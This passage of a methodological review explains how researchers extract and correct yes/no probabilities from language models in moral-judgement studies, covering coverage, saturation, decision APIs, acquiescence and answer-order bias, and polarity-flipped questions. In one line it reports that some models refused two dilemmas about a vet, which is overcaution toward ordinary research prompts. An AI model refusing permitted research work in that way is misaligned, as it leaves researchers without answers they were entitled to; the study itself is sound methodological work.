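A study that reports raw yes-probabilities finds an effect of edit A and none of edit B, while one that reports normalised values finds the opposite. Edit A has made the model less likely to give a one-word answer without changing the balance between "yes" and "no". Edit B has shifted probability from "no" to other openings, which could mean that the model's denial is softer or just longer. Reading some full replies would show which. If the study reports coverage alongside either number, readers can at least see that the replies need checking.

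Some of the missing probability may go to other ways of saying "yes", such as "Correct", "Absolutely" or "He did". Ari Holtzman, Peter West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). At the time, researchers often gave a model a question without listing the options, then scored each option by the probability of its exact words. In the paper's opening example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". The model gives most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same but isn't an option, and "puddle" scores higher than "whirlpool bath". Different wordings of the same idea divide its probability, so an idea with many common wordings can score lower than an idea with only one.

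Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each option's probability with its probability after a neutral prompt, a form of baseline correction. The problem is milder for yes/no questions because most of the competition is between spellings, whose probabilities the researcher can add up. Telling the model which words to use removes much of the remaining competition. No list of synonyms is complete, though, and a study that adds "Correct" to the "yes" list should also add "Incorrect" to the "no" list, or the extra forms will bias the result toward "yes".

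### Choosing a prompt by its coverage

If low coverage makes a reading hard to interpret, the obvious response is to reword the prompt until coverage is high. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made this a rule in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They used language models to rerun classic experiments on people, including the ultimatum game, in which a participant accepts or rejects an offer of money. They wrote their prompts as records of an experiment. One described a Ms. Olson, who had to say whether a sentence was grammatical or ungrammatical, and ended with "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was". They could simulate many participants by changing the name.

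Aher and colleagues call this a k-choice prompt. The researcher supplies a prompt $s$ and $k$ valid completions $c_1, \dots, c_k$, and the probability of each choice is

$$p_i = \frac{p(s\,c_i)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \le k} p(s\,c_j)$$

They call $Z$ the validity rate. Taken literally, $p(s\,c_j)$ is the probability of the prompt and the completion together, which is tiny for any long prompt. Dividing each $p(s\,c_j)$ by the probability of the prompt turns $Z$ into the coverage and leaves the $p_i$ unchanged, because the factor cancels. With "yes" and "no" as the two completions, $p_1$ is the normalised yes-probability.

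Their rule is to reword the prompt until $Z$ is close to 1, and only then to run the experiment and test the hypothesis. In three of their experiments, four of the models gave valid answers between 88.0% and 99.5% of the time. The rule is meant to prevent p-hacking, which here would mean trying wordings until one gives the result the researcher hoped for. Models are sensitive to wording, so a researcher who looked at the outcome after every change would probably find such a wording. Looking only at $Z$ while rewording the prompt keeps the researcher from choosing a wording for the result it gives.

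This rule is useful but limited. Two wordings can both have a coverage of 0.98 and give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Raising coverage can also remove information. The instruction "Answer yes or no, with no other words" rules out "partly", which might have been the model's most likely reply about Billy. Coverage rises towards 1, but the "yes" probability now comes from a forced choice. That may be what the researcher wants, particularly if the human participants faced the same two options, but it's a different question from one that allows "partly".

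High coverage shows that the model has followed the format, but the reading may still not measure the intended judgement. If a prompt ordered the model to reply "yes" whatever the story contained, coverage would be near 1 and the reading would measure obedience. In the wisdom-of-crowds experiment by Aher and colleagues, models simulated people estimating quantities that few people know. With some of the more recent GPT models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 degrees centigrade for the melting point of aluminium. These answers would pass any check on format, but they didn't simulate human guessing, because real people's estimates would be scattered widely around the right answer.

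### Probabilities pressed against 0 and 1

Instruction tuning usually reduces the coverage problem but introduces a second problem, saturation, where the probabilities of "yes" are so close to 0 or 1 that differences between items are hard to see. Suppose that permission for Billy to ride lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1. If the log-odds fall from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability drops from 0.62 to 0.38, but if they fall from 6 to 5, it drops only from 0.998 to 0.993. The change in log-odds is the same in both cases, but a chart of probabilities would show it only in the first.

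A model can strongly favour one first token even when a much less likely one would lead to a correct answer almost as often. Kim and No (2026) showed this in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, a paper about training reasoning models, by studying the words that open solutions to mathematics problems, typically "First", "Let" or "To". On a set of school-level problems, the most likely opening token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average probability of 0.653, about 50,000 times that of the twentieth most likely, which had 0.000013. Kim and No then forced the model to begin with one or the other and let it finish normally. It solved 87.69% of the problems after the most likely token and 85.41% after the twentieth.

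Across models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the most likely opening token was roughly a thousand to ten million times as probable as the twentieth. The base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability more widely than the instruction-tuned version, and its answers became less accurate as their opening tokens became less likely. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on a single token, although its accuracy depended less on the opening token.

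Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern. The common training method that Kim and No studied rewards correct solutions and gives every token in a solution the same credit, including the opening word. The most common opening appears in the most correct solutions, so it gets the most credit and becomes even more common. The probability of the top token rose steadily during this training.

These are openings of mathematical solutions, where "First" and "Let" can both lead to the right answer, so the result doesn't transfer directly to yes/no questions, where "Yes" and "No" can't both be right. But a first-token probability near 1 can still come from a habit that training has amplified. A probability of 0.999 for "Yes" about Billy may therefore partly reflect how the model tends to begin replies to this sort of question, and how much can't be determined from the number alone.

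Log-odds are the better scale for saturated readings, because equal changes in the logits produce equal changes in the log-odds. However, a few extreme items can dominate an average over stories, since a change from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds. Log-odds can also be imprecise, because many models compute their logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two stories whose logits differ by less may get identical readings. Running the model in 32-bit arithmetic solves this but takes more memory.

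Log-odds also do not bring back distinctions that training has removed. At a log-odds of 9, the probability of "no" is about one in 8,000, and small changes in it may reflect typing errors and odd phrasing in the training text more than they reflect Billy. Whether such differences are informative can be tested by checking if the log-odds put stories in the same order as people's ratings, even among stories where the probability of "yes" is above 0.99. If the order is unrelated to the ratings, the model has in effect given the same answer to all of those stories.

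### What the provider lets you see

Everything so far assumes that the researcher can see the probability of any token. With an open-weight model they can, because the software returns the whole distribution. Commercial interfaces may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, or no probabilities at all. Providers also change what they return, so a study should record the exact model, the date and how many token probabilities the interface returned at each position.

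A short list of tokens causes trouble when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Suppose an interface returns 20 tokens, with "Yes" at 0.95, "yes" at 0.03 and the twentieth token at 0.00002, and no form of "no" is among them. Some scripts would set the probability of "no" to zero, which makes the log-odds infinite. Others would drop the story, which removes the cases where the probabilities are most extreme. But a missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list. If the researcher counts four one-token forms of "no", their total is at most 0.00008, and the log-odds are at least ln(0.98 / 0.00008), or 9.4. The researcher can therefore record the log-odds as "9.4 or more". With only five tokens on the list and the fifth at 0.001, the same calculation gives "5.5 or more".

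Reasoning models need a different approach, since "yes" has no meaningful probability until the model has finished its reasoning. Forcing an answer straight away, where the interface allows it, gives a number for a model that hasn't reasoned, and reasoning can also change a model's lean towards one answer. Otherwise the researcher samples complete replies and counts. With $n$ samples and a true share of $p$, the standard error is

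$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 70 of 100 replies are "yes", the standard error is 0.046 and the 95% margin is about plus or minus 0.09. Comparing two versions of a story takes many more samples, because both estimates have sampling error. A study needs about 600 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.60 to 0.52. Fewer replies per story are needed when only the average over many stories matters. With ten replies to each of 144 stories, the sampling error of the average is about 0.013, although the estimate for any single story is still imprecise.

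Counting works worst on saturated questions. If all 100 replies are "yes", the true probability could still be as low as 0.97, and the sample can't distinguish 0.98 from 0.9999. With only ten identical replies, it could be as low as 0.74. Nie and colleagues stopped repeated sampling after getting ten identical answers to a few stories. From then on they took single answers and scored each as a probability of 1, so some of the true probabilities may be well below 1.

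When a reasoning model has open weights, a researcher can combine the two methods by sampling several chains of reasoning, reading the probability of "yes" after each one, and averaging those probabilities instead of counting answers. This is never less precise than counting. It helps a lot if the probabilities are often in the middle, but hardly at all if each one is near 0.99 or 0.01, because the reasoning has then already determined the answer and the variation is between chains.

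### Interfaces that return only a probability

Decision models have been on sale since September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the first of them, Jev, from TypeSafe AI. The user sends Jev a text and one or more questions, and Jev returns numbers. Each question can call for a yes or no, a choice among options, or a score on a scale. The yes/no type is called "Noul", short for Bernoulli, after the statistical term for a variable with two outcomes. The user provides a statement, and Jev returns its confidence that the statement is true as a number between 0 and 1.

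OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, generally available from 22 October. Its developer guide, *Decisions*, describes the same three functions: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) adds that the service runs on the company's language model GPT-6 Luna and is up to ten times faster than asking Luna in the ordinary way. Google released its version, Gemini Decision 1, on 11 November.

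| | Jev | OpenAI Decisions API | Gemini Decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a yes/no answer | noul | predicate | yes_no |
| Accepts | Text and structured data | Also images | Also images, audio, video and PDFs |
| Price per million input tokens | 4.2 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |

Output is free with all three, so a thousand stories of 200 tokens each would cost two cents or less. This price is attractive to someone who would otherwise sample hundreds of replies from a reasoning model, and the survey audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shows that researchers have begun to use models like these three.

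The probabilities look different from one provider to another. Willison (2026) tested Gemini on the day of its launch with a video of a giant robot stomping around New York. Gemini gave a probability of 0.92 that the video showed a robot, 0.05 that it showed a dragon, 0.92 that it was set in the USA and 0.08 that it was set in France. Willison wrote that Jev and OpenAI both return 1.0 or 0.0 for yes/no questions. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives a consistent example from OpenAI, whose service returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals.

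Willison's statement is too strong for Jev. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows answers recorded on 21 September about a customer's complaint that payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. Willison may have been thinking of questions with obvious answers, or the service may have changed between September and November. A researcher should try a dozen borderline stories before relying on one of these services. If the replies are all 0.0 and 1.0, the interface gives no more detail than a written "yes" or "no", and the log-odds are undefined.

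Graded values aren't necessarily better. If Gemini's 0.92 is calibrated, about 8 in 100 answers with that value should be wrong, which seems a lot for questions as easy as whether a video has a robot in it. Four answers are too few to tell whether the values reflect real doubt or a correction that pulls every answer towards the middle. For a study of judgements, the useful test is whether the numbers also separate a clear case from a slightly less clear one.

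None of these numbers should be treated as the probability of the token "yes" unless the provider defines it that way. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) calls Google's decisions "calibrated", which is a claim about how often the answers are right. A company could achieve calibration by adjusting token probabilities afterwards, or by training a separate output that doesn't use the token vocabulary. A service that runs on GPT-6 Luna might not return the probability that Luna would give to "yes" in a chat. A number from such an interface is best reported as a separate readout, with the name and version of the service.

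The researcher also loses most of the checks described above. There is no coverage to check, so a question that fits neither answer gets a number like any other. Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", and Cupertino ranked first and East Palo Alto last. It isn't clear what that ranking measures, and Jev returns no text, so it can't give reasons. The cut-off between yes and no needs checking too. Husain and Saha (2026) report in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people use the default of 0.50 without testing whether it suits their task, and recommend tuning it on examples. Tuning requires known answers, which questions about blame don't have.

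Programmers began building open imitations within a week of Jev's launch. One of them, Kev, starts from the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 and comes in three sizes of up to 9 billion parameters. Researchers can at least find out how an open imitation computes its number, and compare that number with the underlying model's ordinary probability of "yes".

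## Wording, answer order and reversed questions

Even a carefully extracted probability of "yes" combines the model's verdict with any bias towards the word "yes" or towards the answer listed first. Sampling a thousand answers to "Do you approve of Billy climbing on? Answer yes or no" would only measure the combined effect more precisely. To separate the three, the researcher also has to use versions of the question in which "no" expresses approval and versions that list "no" first.

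### Acquiescence and the reversed question

Survey researchers have long dealt with this problem in people, who tend to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. This is called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 1999 estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at about 10%. One explanation is that people defer to the questioner, who seems to have authority. Because of acquiescence, questionnaire designers often avoid yes/no and agree/disagree questions, preferring "Is the weather good or bad?" to "Is the weather good?" When they can't avoid them, they can word half the items in reverse.

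The same reversal, or polarity flip, works on a model. After "Do you approve of Billy climbing on?", the researcher asks in a separate request, "Do you oppose Billy climbing on?" Huang turns the two answers into two numbers. Both start from the probability of endorsing the same course, which here is Billy's climbing on. Call this probability $p_+$ when "yes" endorses the course and $p_-$ when "no" endorses it. Then

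$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ is the stance and $b$ is the bias.

To see why this works, suppose the model would endorse the course with probability $p$ if it had no lean, and that its lean adds $\delta$ to the probability of "yes" on any question. The "approve" question then gives $p_+ = p + \delta$. On the "oppose" question, the lean lowers the probability of "no" by the same amount, so $p_- = p - \delta$. Adding the two cancels the lean and leaves $2p$, which depends only on the stance, while subtracting $p_-$ from $p_+$ leaves $2\delta$, twice the lean. Subtracting 1 from the sum puts the stance on a scale from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour).

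Suppose the model says "yes" to "approve" with probability 0.8 and "yes" to "oppose" with probability 0.6. Then $p_+ = 0.8$ and $p_- = 0.4$, so $z = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$. The model mildly favours letting Billy on, but its lean towards "yes" is larger. The first question alone would suggest strong approval, and the second alone would suggest opposition. A positive $b$ means that the model says "yes" too often for its two answers to be consistent. The average share of "yes" over both questions is $(1 + b)/2$, here 70%.

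The method assumes that approving and opposing are opposites. But a person with no view could honestly answer "no" to both questions, which gives $b = -1$ without any bias towards the word "no". Deciding whether a negative $b$ reflects bias or indifference takes evidence beyond the two forced answers.

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of $z$ and $b$ can't add up to more than 1. If a model's bias $b$ is −0.9, its stance $z$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so its answers can hardly differ between a story it approves of and one it condemns.

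### Which way do models lean?

The best-known finding on moral questions comes from *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Its first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing even more often than people did. This could reflect a preference for inaction or for the word "no", because "no" is the answer for doing nothing when the question is "Should you do it?" A second study, with 490 people, rephrased the dilemmas to change which act "no" stood for. The models other than GPT-4o still tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, and the human participants showed no such tendency. The pattern held across different prompting methods, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

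Braun looked for acquiescence outside morality and also reported a pull towards "no". The material was nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish, and five models answered each item in several forms:

- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'."
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid? Just answer 'Yes' or 'No'."
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid? Just answer 'Yes' or 'No'."

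In English, all five models rejected the description "valid" more often in the agreement form than in the neutral one. Four of the five also answered "no" more often to the disagreement question, and Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

The English counts don't support that conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B chose the second option ("Void" in the example) 479 times out of 3,394 in the neutral form, and answered "no" 1,390 times in the disagreement form. Braun compares these two numbers and sees a rise. But "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so the right comparison is with the 2,915 times the model chose the first option. Compared with that, "no" became much rarer. Putting the agreement and disagreement questions together gives the bias $b$ for each model:

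| Model (English tasks) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Four of the models lean towards "yes" by this measure, and GPT-4o doesn't lean either way. But in Braun's data, models reject a description more often when a question asks about it alone than when the question offers an alternative. Part of this difference may be an order effect, because the neutral form always listed the same option first.

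Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used questions with known answers, which removes the doubt about indifference. A typical prompt contains the statement that Savir will probably go to a party, followed by the question "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The benchmark has 14,320 such prompts, covering valid and invalid inferences, each in a plain and a negated form. They defined bias as a model's accuracy where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy where "no" is correct. If the model always answers yes or no, this equals twice the share of "yes" answers, minus 1, so it is on the same scale as $b$.

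The direction of the bias depended on the model. Across 29 models, the bias ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model, which said "yes" to nearly everything, to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. It had no simple relationship to model size. Within the Qwen 3 family, it was +0.53 at 1.7 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Only nine models beat guessing on both kinds of item. A model with almost no bias could still be inaccurate, as Llama-3.1-8B was, with a bias of +0.03 and an accuracy of about 46%.

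Even a single model's bias can vary from one set of questions to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of +0.10 on these logical questions, but −0.27 on Huang's moral dilemmas with reasoning switched off. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were −0.34 and +0.01. A researcher therefore can't take a model's bias from one study and apply it to another.

### How to write the reversed question

Hasan and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on how a question expresses negation. "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" have the same literal meaning, but accuracy averaged over the models was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

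Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5% is too far below chance to be explained by confusion alone. The model was probably answering a different question. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" is a request to confirm that Savir might be there, so someone who thinks so will say "yes", but the scoring counts that as an error. "Does it not follow that…?" had the same problem and brought average accuracy down to 29.2%.

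Braun included a "Don't you agree…?" form and warned that its "yes" is ambiguous for the same reason. A reversed question should therefore use a word with the opposite meaning, such as "oppose" or "false", and avoid "not". The causal question about Billy has no natural opposite, so "Is it false that Billy caused the horse to break?" is probably the safest choice. "Is it false that…?" was the best of the negated forms in the benchmark, but its accuracy was only 58.4%, compared with 71.0% for "Is it true that…?"

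### Options, labels and order

The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran a study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models such dilemmas and estimated how strongly their choices favoured, say, the young over the old. Each prompt described two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better. Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on 50,000 dilemmas, and then changed the case labels.

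The content of the dilemmas stayed the same, and only the labels on the outcomes changed. When the first outcome was labelled "Case 2" and the second "Case 1", the model strongly favored "Case 1" whatever it contained. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all of its estimated preferences reversed.

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the labels aren't balanced. Suppose the outcome that saves the younger group appears as "Case 2" in 60% of the dilemmas. A model that always answers "Case 2" will pick that outcome 60% of the time and appear to favour the young. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's procedure distributed the characters' attributes unevenly over the two labels. With balanced data, some models' preferences on several of the dimensions disappeared.

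In a yes/no question, the label and its place in the list can be separated by crossing the polarity flip with the order of the answers, so that half of the prompts end with "yes or no" and half with "no or yes". That makes four prompts per story. Here are invented readings for Billy:

| Question | Answers listed as | P(yes) | P(endorse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes or no | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Oppose? | yes or no | 0.60 | 0.40 |
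| Approve? | no or yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Oppose? | no or yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The bias is 0.4 in the first order and 0.1 in the second. The average of the two, 0.25, is what Huang calls the word effect, which favours "yes" whether it comes first or second. Half of the difference, 0.15, is the position effect, which favours whichever answer comes first. The two effects add up to the 0.4 that a study using the usual "yes or no" order would find. The stance, averaged over the two orders, is also 0.25.

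The word effect could have two sources, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. A model might give the word "no" a lower probability regardless of its meaning, or it might tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separates these possibilities with neutral labels. Half of the prompts end with "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and the other half swap the labels. Combining the two label assignments with the two verbs and the two orders gives eight prompts. If the model favors the affirmative answer even when its label and position vary, Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

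### What Huang found

Huang's study is the largest on this problem. It uses 20 moral dilemmas in which a sacrifice or a broken rule would bring a greater benefit. Nineteen of the story texts come word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The study tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several reasoning settings. This made 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million requests in total. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused two about a vet.

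These are results for five models with reasoning switched off. A negative bias is a pull towards "no", and a negative position effect is a pull towards the answer listed last:

| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
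| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. It favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, the last answer in the list. Its verdict attachment was close to zero, so it wasn't especially inclined to reject what the questions proposed. Its figures are less reliable than the others because it often failed to give a plain "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete.

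Listing "no" first would remove most of Haiku 4.5's bias. The position effect changes sign with the order, so a study that always wrote "no or yes" would have found a bias of about −0.07 instead of −0.74. People answering written surveys tend towards the first option, unlike Haiku 4.5, which tends towards the second.

Huang gives good reasons to doubt that Sonnet 4.5 is just indifferent, neither approving nor opposing. When the models could answer in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action. Also, by Huang's measure, Sonnet 4.5 was close to undecided on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4 mini on 17 of them. If indifference produced the "no" answers, both models should have shown them, but GPT-5.4 mini's word effect was only +0.01.

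Luna is the opposite case. An ordinary check with reversed questions and both answer orders would have found almost nothing wrong with it. But with A and B as labels, it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time on questions where the average should have been 50%. It also favoured the affirmative with 1 and 2 as labels (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

The yes/no format may have hidden an inclination to affirm, perhaps because an equally strong pull towards the word "no" cancelled it. Or the label format may produce the inclination. To answer "A for yes", a model has to form a verdict and then translate it into a label, and models may do this differently from answering "yes". Huang's results don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that finding no bias in one format is weak evidence that there is none in another.

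### A second way to reverse the question

The title of Huang's first version attributed the yes-no bias to "answer order and wording, not shifts in moral judgment". This fitted the commercial models in that version, none of which showed much verdict attachment on neutral labels. The second version added models that did, such as Sonnet 5 and Luna. Order and wording therefore don't fully explain the bias in every model, since some lean towards the affirmative verdict whatever its label.

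A test in the supplement to the second version weakens its most striking number. Huang rewrote the whole question for three of the models, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", so that "yes" to one wording endorsed the sacrifice and "yes" to the other endorsed the rule. An invented example would be "Should the doctor give the drug?" and "Should the doctor withhold the drug?" Rewriting the whole question is closer to what Cheung and colleagues did.

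With A/B labels, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 under the first method to +0.13 under the second, and the interval for the second figure included zero. Luna's word effect went from −0.03 to −0.29. The two Claude models favoured "no" under both methods, and more strongly under the second, moving from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question, and for Luna, so does whether it is a verdict attachment or a word effect.

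### Where the bias is largest

A lean matters most when the model is nearly undecided. If it strongly favours one side, both versions of the question get the same answer and $b$ is close to zero, however strong the underlying pull. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The size of the pull, in the same units as the stance, is $m$. The parameter $s$ measures how gradually the answers change from "against" to "in favour" as the stance shifts, so a small $s$ means an abrupt switch.

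For Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, the fitted word effect has $m = -0.229$ and $s = 0.218$. The curve then gives these values for an undecided case and for one with a stance of 0.7:

| | $p_+$ ("yes" endorses) | $p_-$ ("no" endorses) | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided story ($\theta = 0$) | 0.26 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
| Story with $\theta = 0.7$ | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| Difference between the stories | 0.64 | 0.25 | |

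The last row matters for any experiment that edits a story and looks for a change. A constant bias doesn't cancel out of the comparison here, although researchers often assume it does because it affects both versions of the story. The same edit raises the probability of endorsement by 0.64 under one wording and by 0.25 under the other, while a model without the pull would show a rise of 0.46.

The problem disappears in log-odds, at least if the curve is right. The log-odds of endorsing are $(\theta \pm m)/s$, so the pull adds or subtracts the same amount for every story, and the two stories differ by 3.2 under both wordings. A researcher who can read token probabilities can therefore convert the two readings to log-odds, then take half their sum as the stance and half their difference as the bias. In the earlier example, the readings of 0.8 and 0.4 have log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41, which give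 a stance of 0.49 and a bias of 0.90.

The curve also explains why a small average bias can have several causes. GPT-5.4 mini had a bias near zero even though it was undecided on almost all of the dilemmas, which is fairly good evidence that the pull is weak. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its average bias is little evidence of how it would answer harder ones. Gemini 3 Flash has two large pulls in opposite directions, according to the fitted curve.

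Huang tested the curve by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas before looking at them. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32, but the average from the old dilemmas would have been a more accurate prediction. The predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position. Researchers who use statistical corrections therefore can't work out from an average effect how much to subtract for any one dilemma.

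### Reasoning helps unevenly

Letting the model reason before it answers reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5 went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5 from −0.74 to −0.42 and Opus 5 from −0.32 to −0.04. For other models the effect was partial, absent or in the wrong direction:

- Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost its position effect (from −0.13 to −0.02) but kept its word effect (−0.15 and −0.16).
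- GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.
- Luna's bias hardly moved (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

Some of the improvement may come from the models giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Haiku 4.5 switched more abruptly between sides when it reasoned, which left fewer stories near the middle, where a bias can show. In log-odds, the fitted word effect was about as large with reasoning (−1.21) as without it (−1.11), though the figure with reasoning is uncertain because so many of the probabilities were at 0 or 1.

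The reasoning setting a researcher chooses is also a poor guide to how much the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests. When Huang allowed it up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used only seven. A study that compares "reasoning" with "no reasoning" should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### Ratings and free text as a check

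Subtracting a bias is only useful if the model has a stable judgement apart from that bias. Huang tested for one by asking for ratings instead of yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable the act was, and separately how acceptable the alternative was. Each question had 12 forms, which combined different wordings, scales and directions. In half of the forms, 0 meant totally unacceptable, and in the other half it meant totally acceptable. Combining the ratings gives the stance $\theta$, from −1 to +1. For each configuration, the typical spread between forms was between 0.10 and 0.21, while stances across the dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 units. So the ratings depended mostly on the dilemma and only slightly on the form of the question.

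Repeating an identical rating question revealed very little. At a temperature of 1, 40% of the repeated questions got the same answer every time. For the typical configuration, chance differences between repeats accounted for about 10% of the variation across forms of a question, and differences between the forms accounted for the rest. A researcher therefore learns more from asking ten wordings once each than from asking one wording ten times.

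In the other check, the model had to describe what it would do in its own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models then recorded the choice made in each reply. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite choices. Across the dilemmas, these choices correlated with the graded ratings at a median of $r = 0.87$ over the 21 configurations tested, and equally well with $z$, the stance from the balanced yes/no questions.

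That result is encouraging for yes/no questions if the researcher balances them. The correlation shows that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but a stance of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in each. The story text also never changed, so if it steers the model, the ratings, the free text and $z$ could all be biased in the same way.

Some differences between models remain after all these checks. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's stance on the sacrificial act was +0.99, while the average for the leading models was −0.67. When the rating scale was reversed, its numbers reversed as they should, and it also chose the sacrifice in free text. A single yes/no question might have shown the same disagreement, but it wouldn't have been enough to rule out a quirk of wording as the cause.

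### From sampled answers to token probabilities

Huang's main results come from counting the written answers of hosted models, so they may not carry over to reading the probability of "yes" directly. The supplement includes a check on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, for which Huang both sampled answers and read the logits at the answer slot. If the two methods agree, the log-odds from the counts should rise one for one with the log-odds from the logits. The slope was 1.00 for Nemotron and 1.11 for Qwen, so for these models at least, a bias in the sampled answers is also a bias in the token probabilities.

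The same check distinguishes the model's decisiveness from the sampling temperature. With reasoning switched on, $s$ fell by about half in both models (from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron), although the sampling was unchanged.

Unlike open-weight models, hosted models can change without notice. Between June and August 2026, the position effect of Sonnet 4.6 on a set of matched questions roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Its bias on the polarity flip remained at −0.273. A researcher who collects "approve" answers in one month and "oppose" answers in another could mistake such a change for a bias, so it is safer to run all versions of a question at the same time.

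### Averaging over question forms

If no single wording is trustworthy, an obvious solution is to use several and average. Nino Scherrer, Claudia Shi and colleagues made this a formal procedure in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), a survey of 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios. They asked about each scenario in six forms: a choice between A and B, a request to repeat the preferred action, and a yes/no question about whether the model preferred one action to the other, each with the actions in both orders. The model's probability of choosing an action is then the average over forms:

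$$P(\text{action}) = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{f=1}^{F} P(\text{action} \mid f)$$

where $F$ is the number of forms. With one "approve" and one "oppose" question, this average is $(p_+ + p_-)/2$, which carries the same information as $z$.

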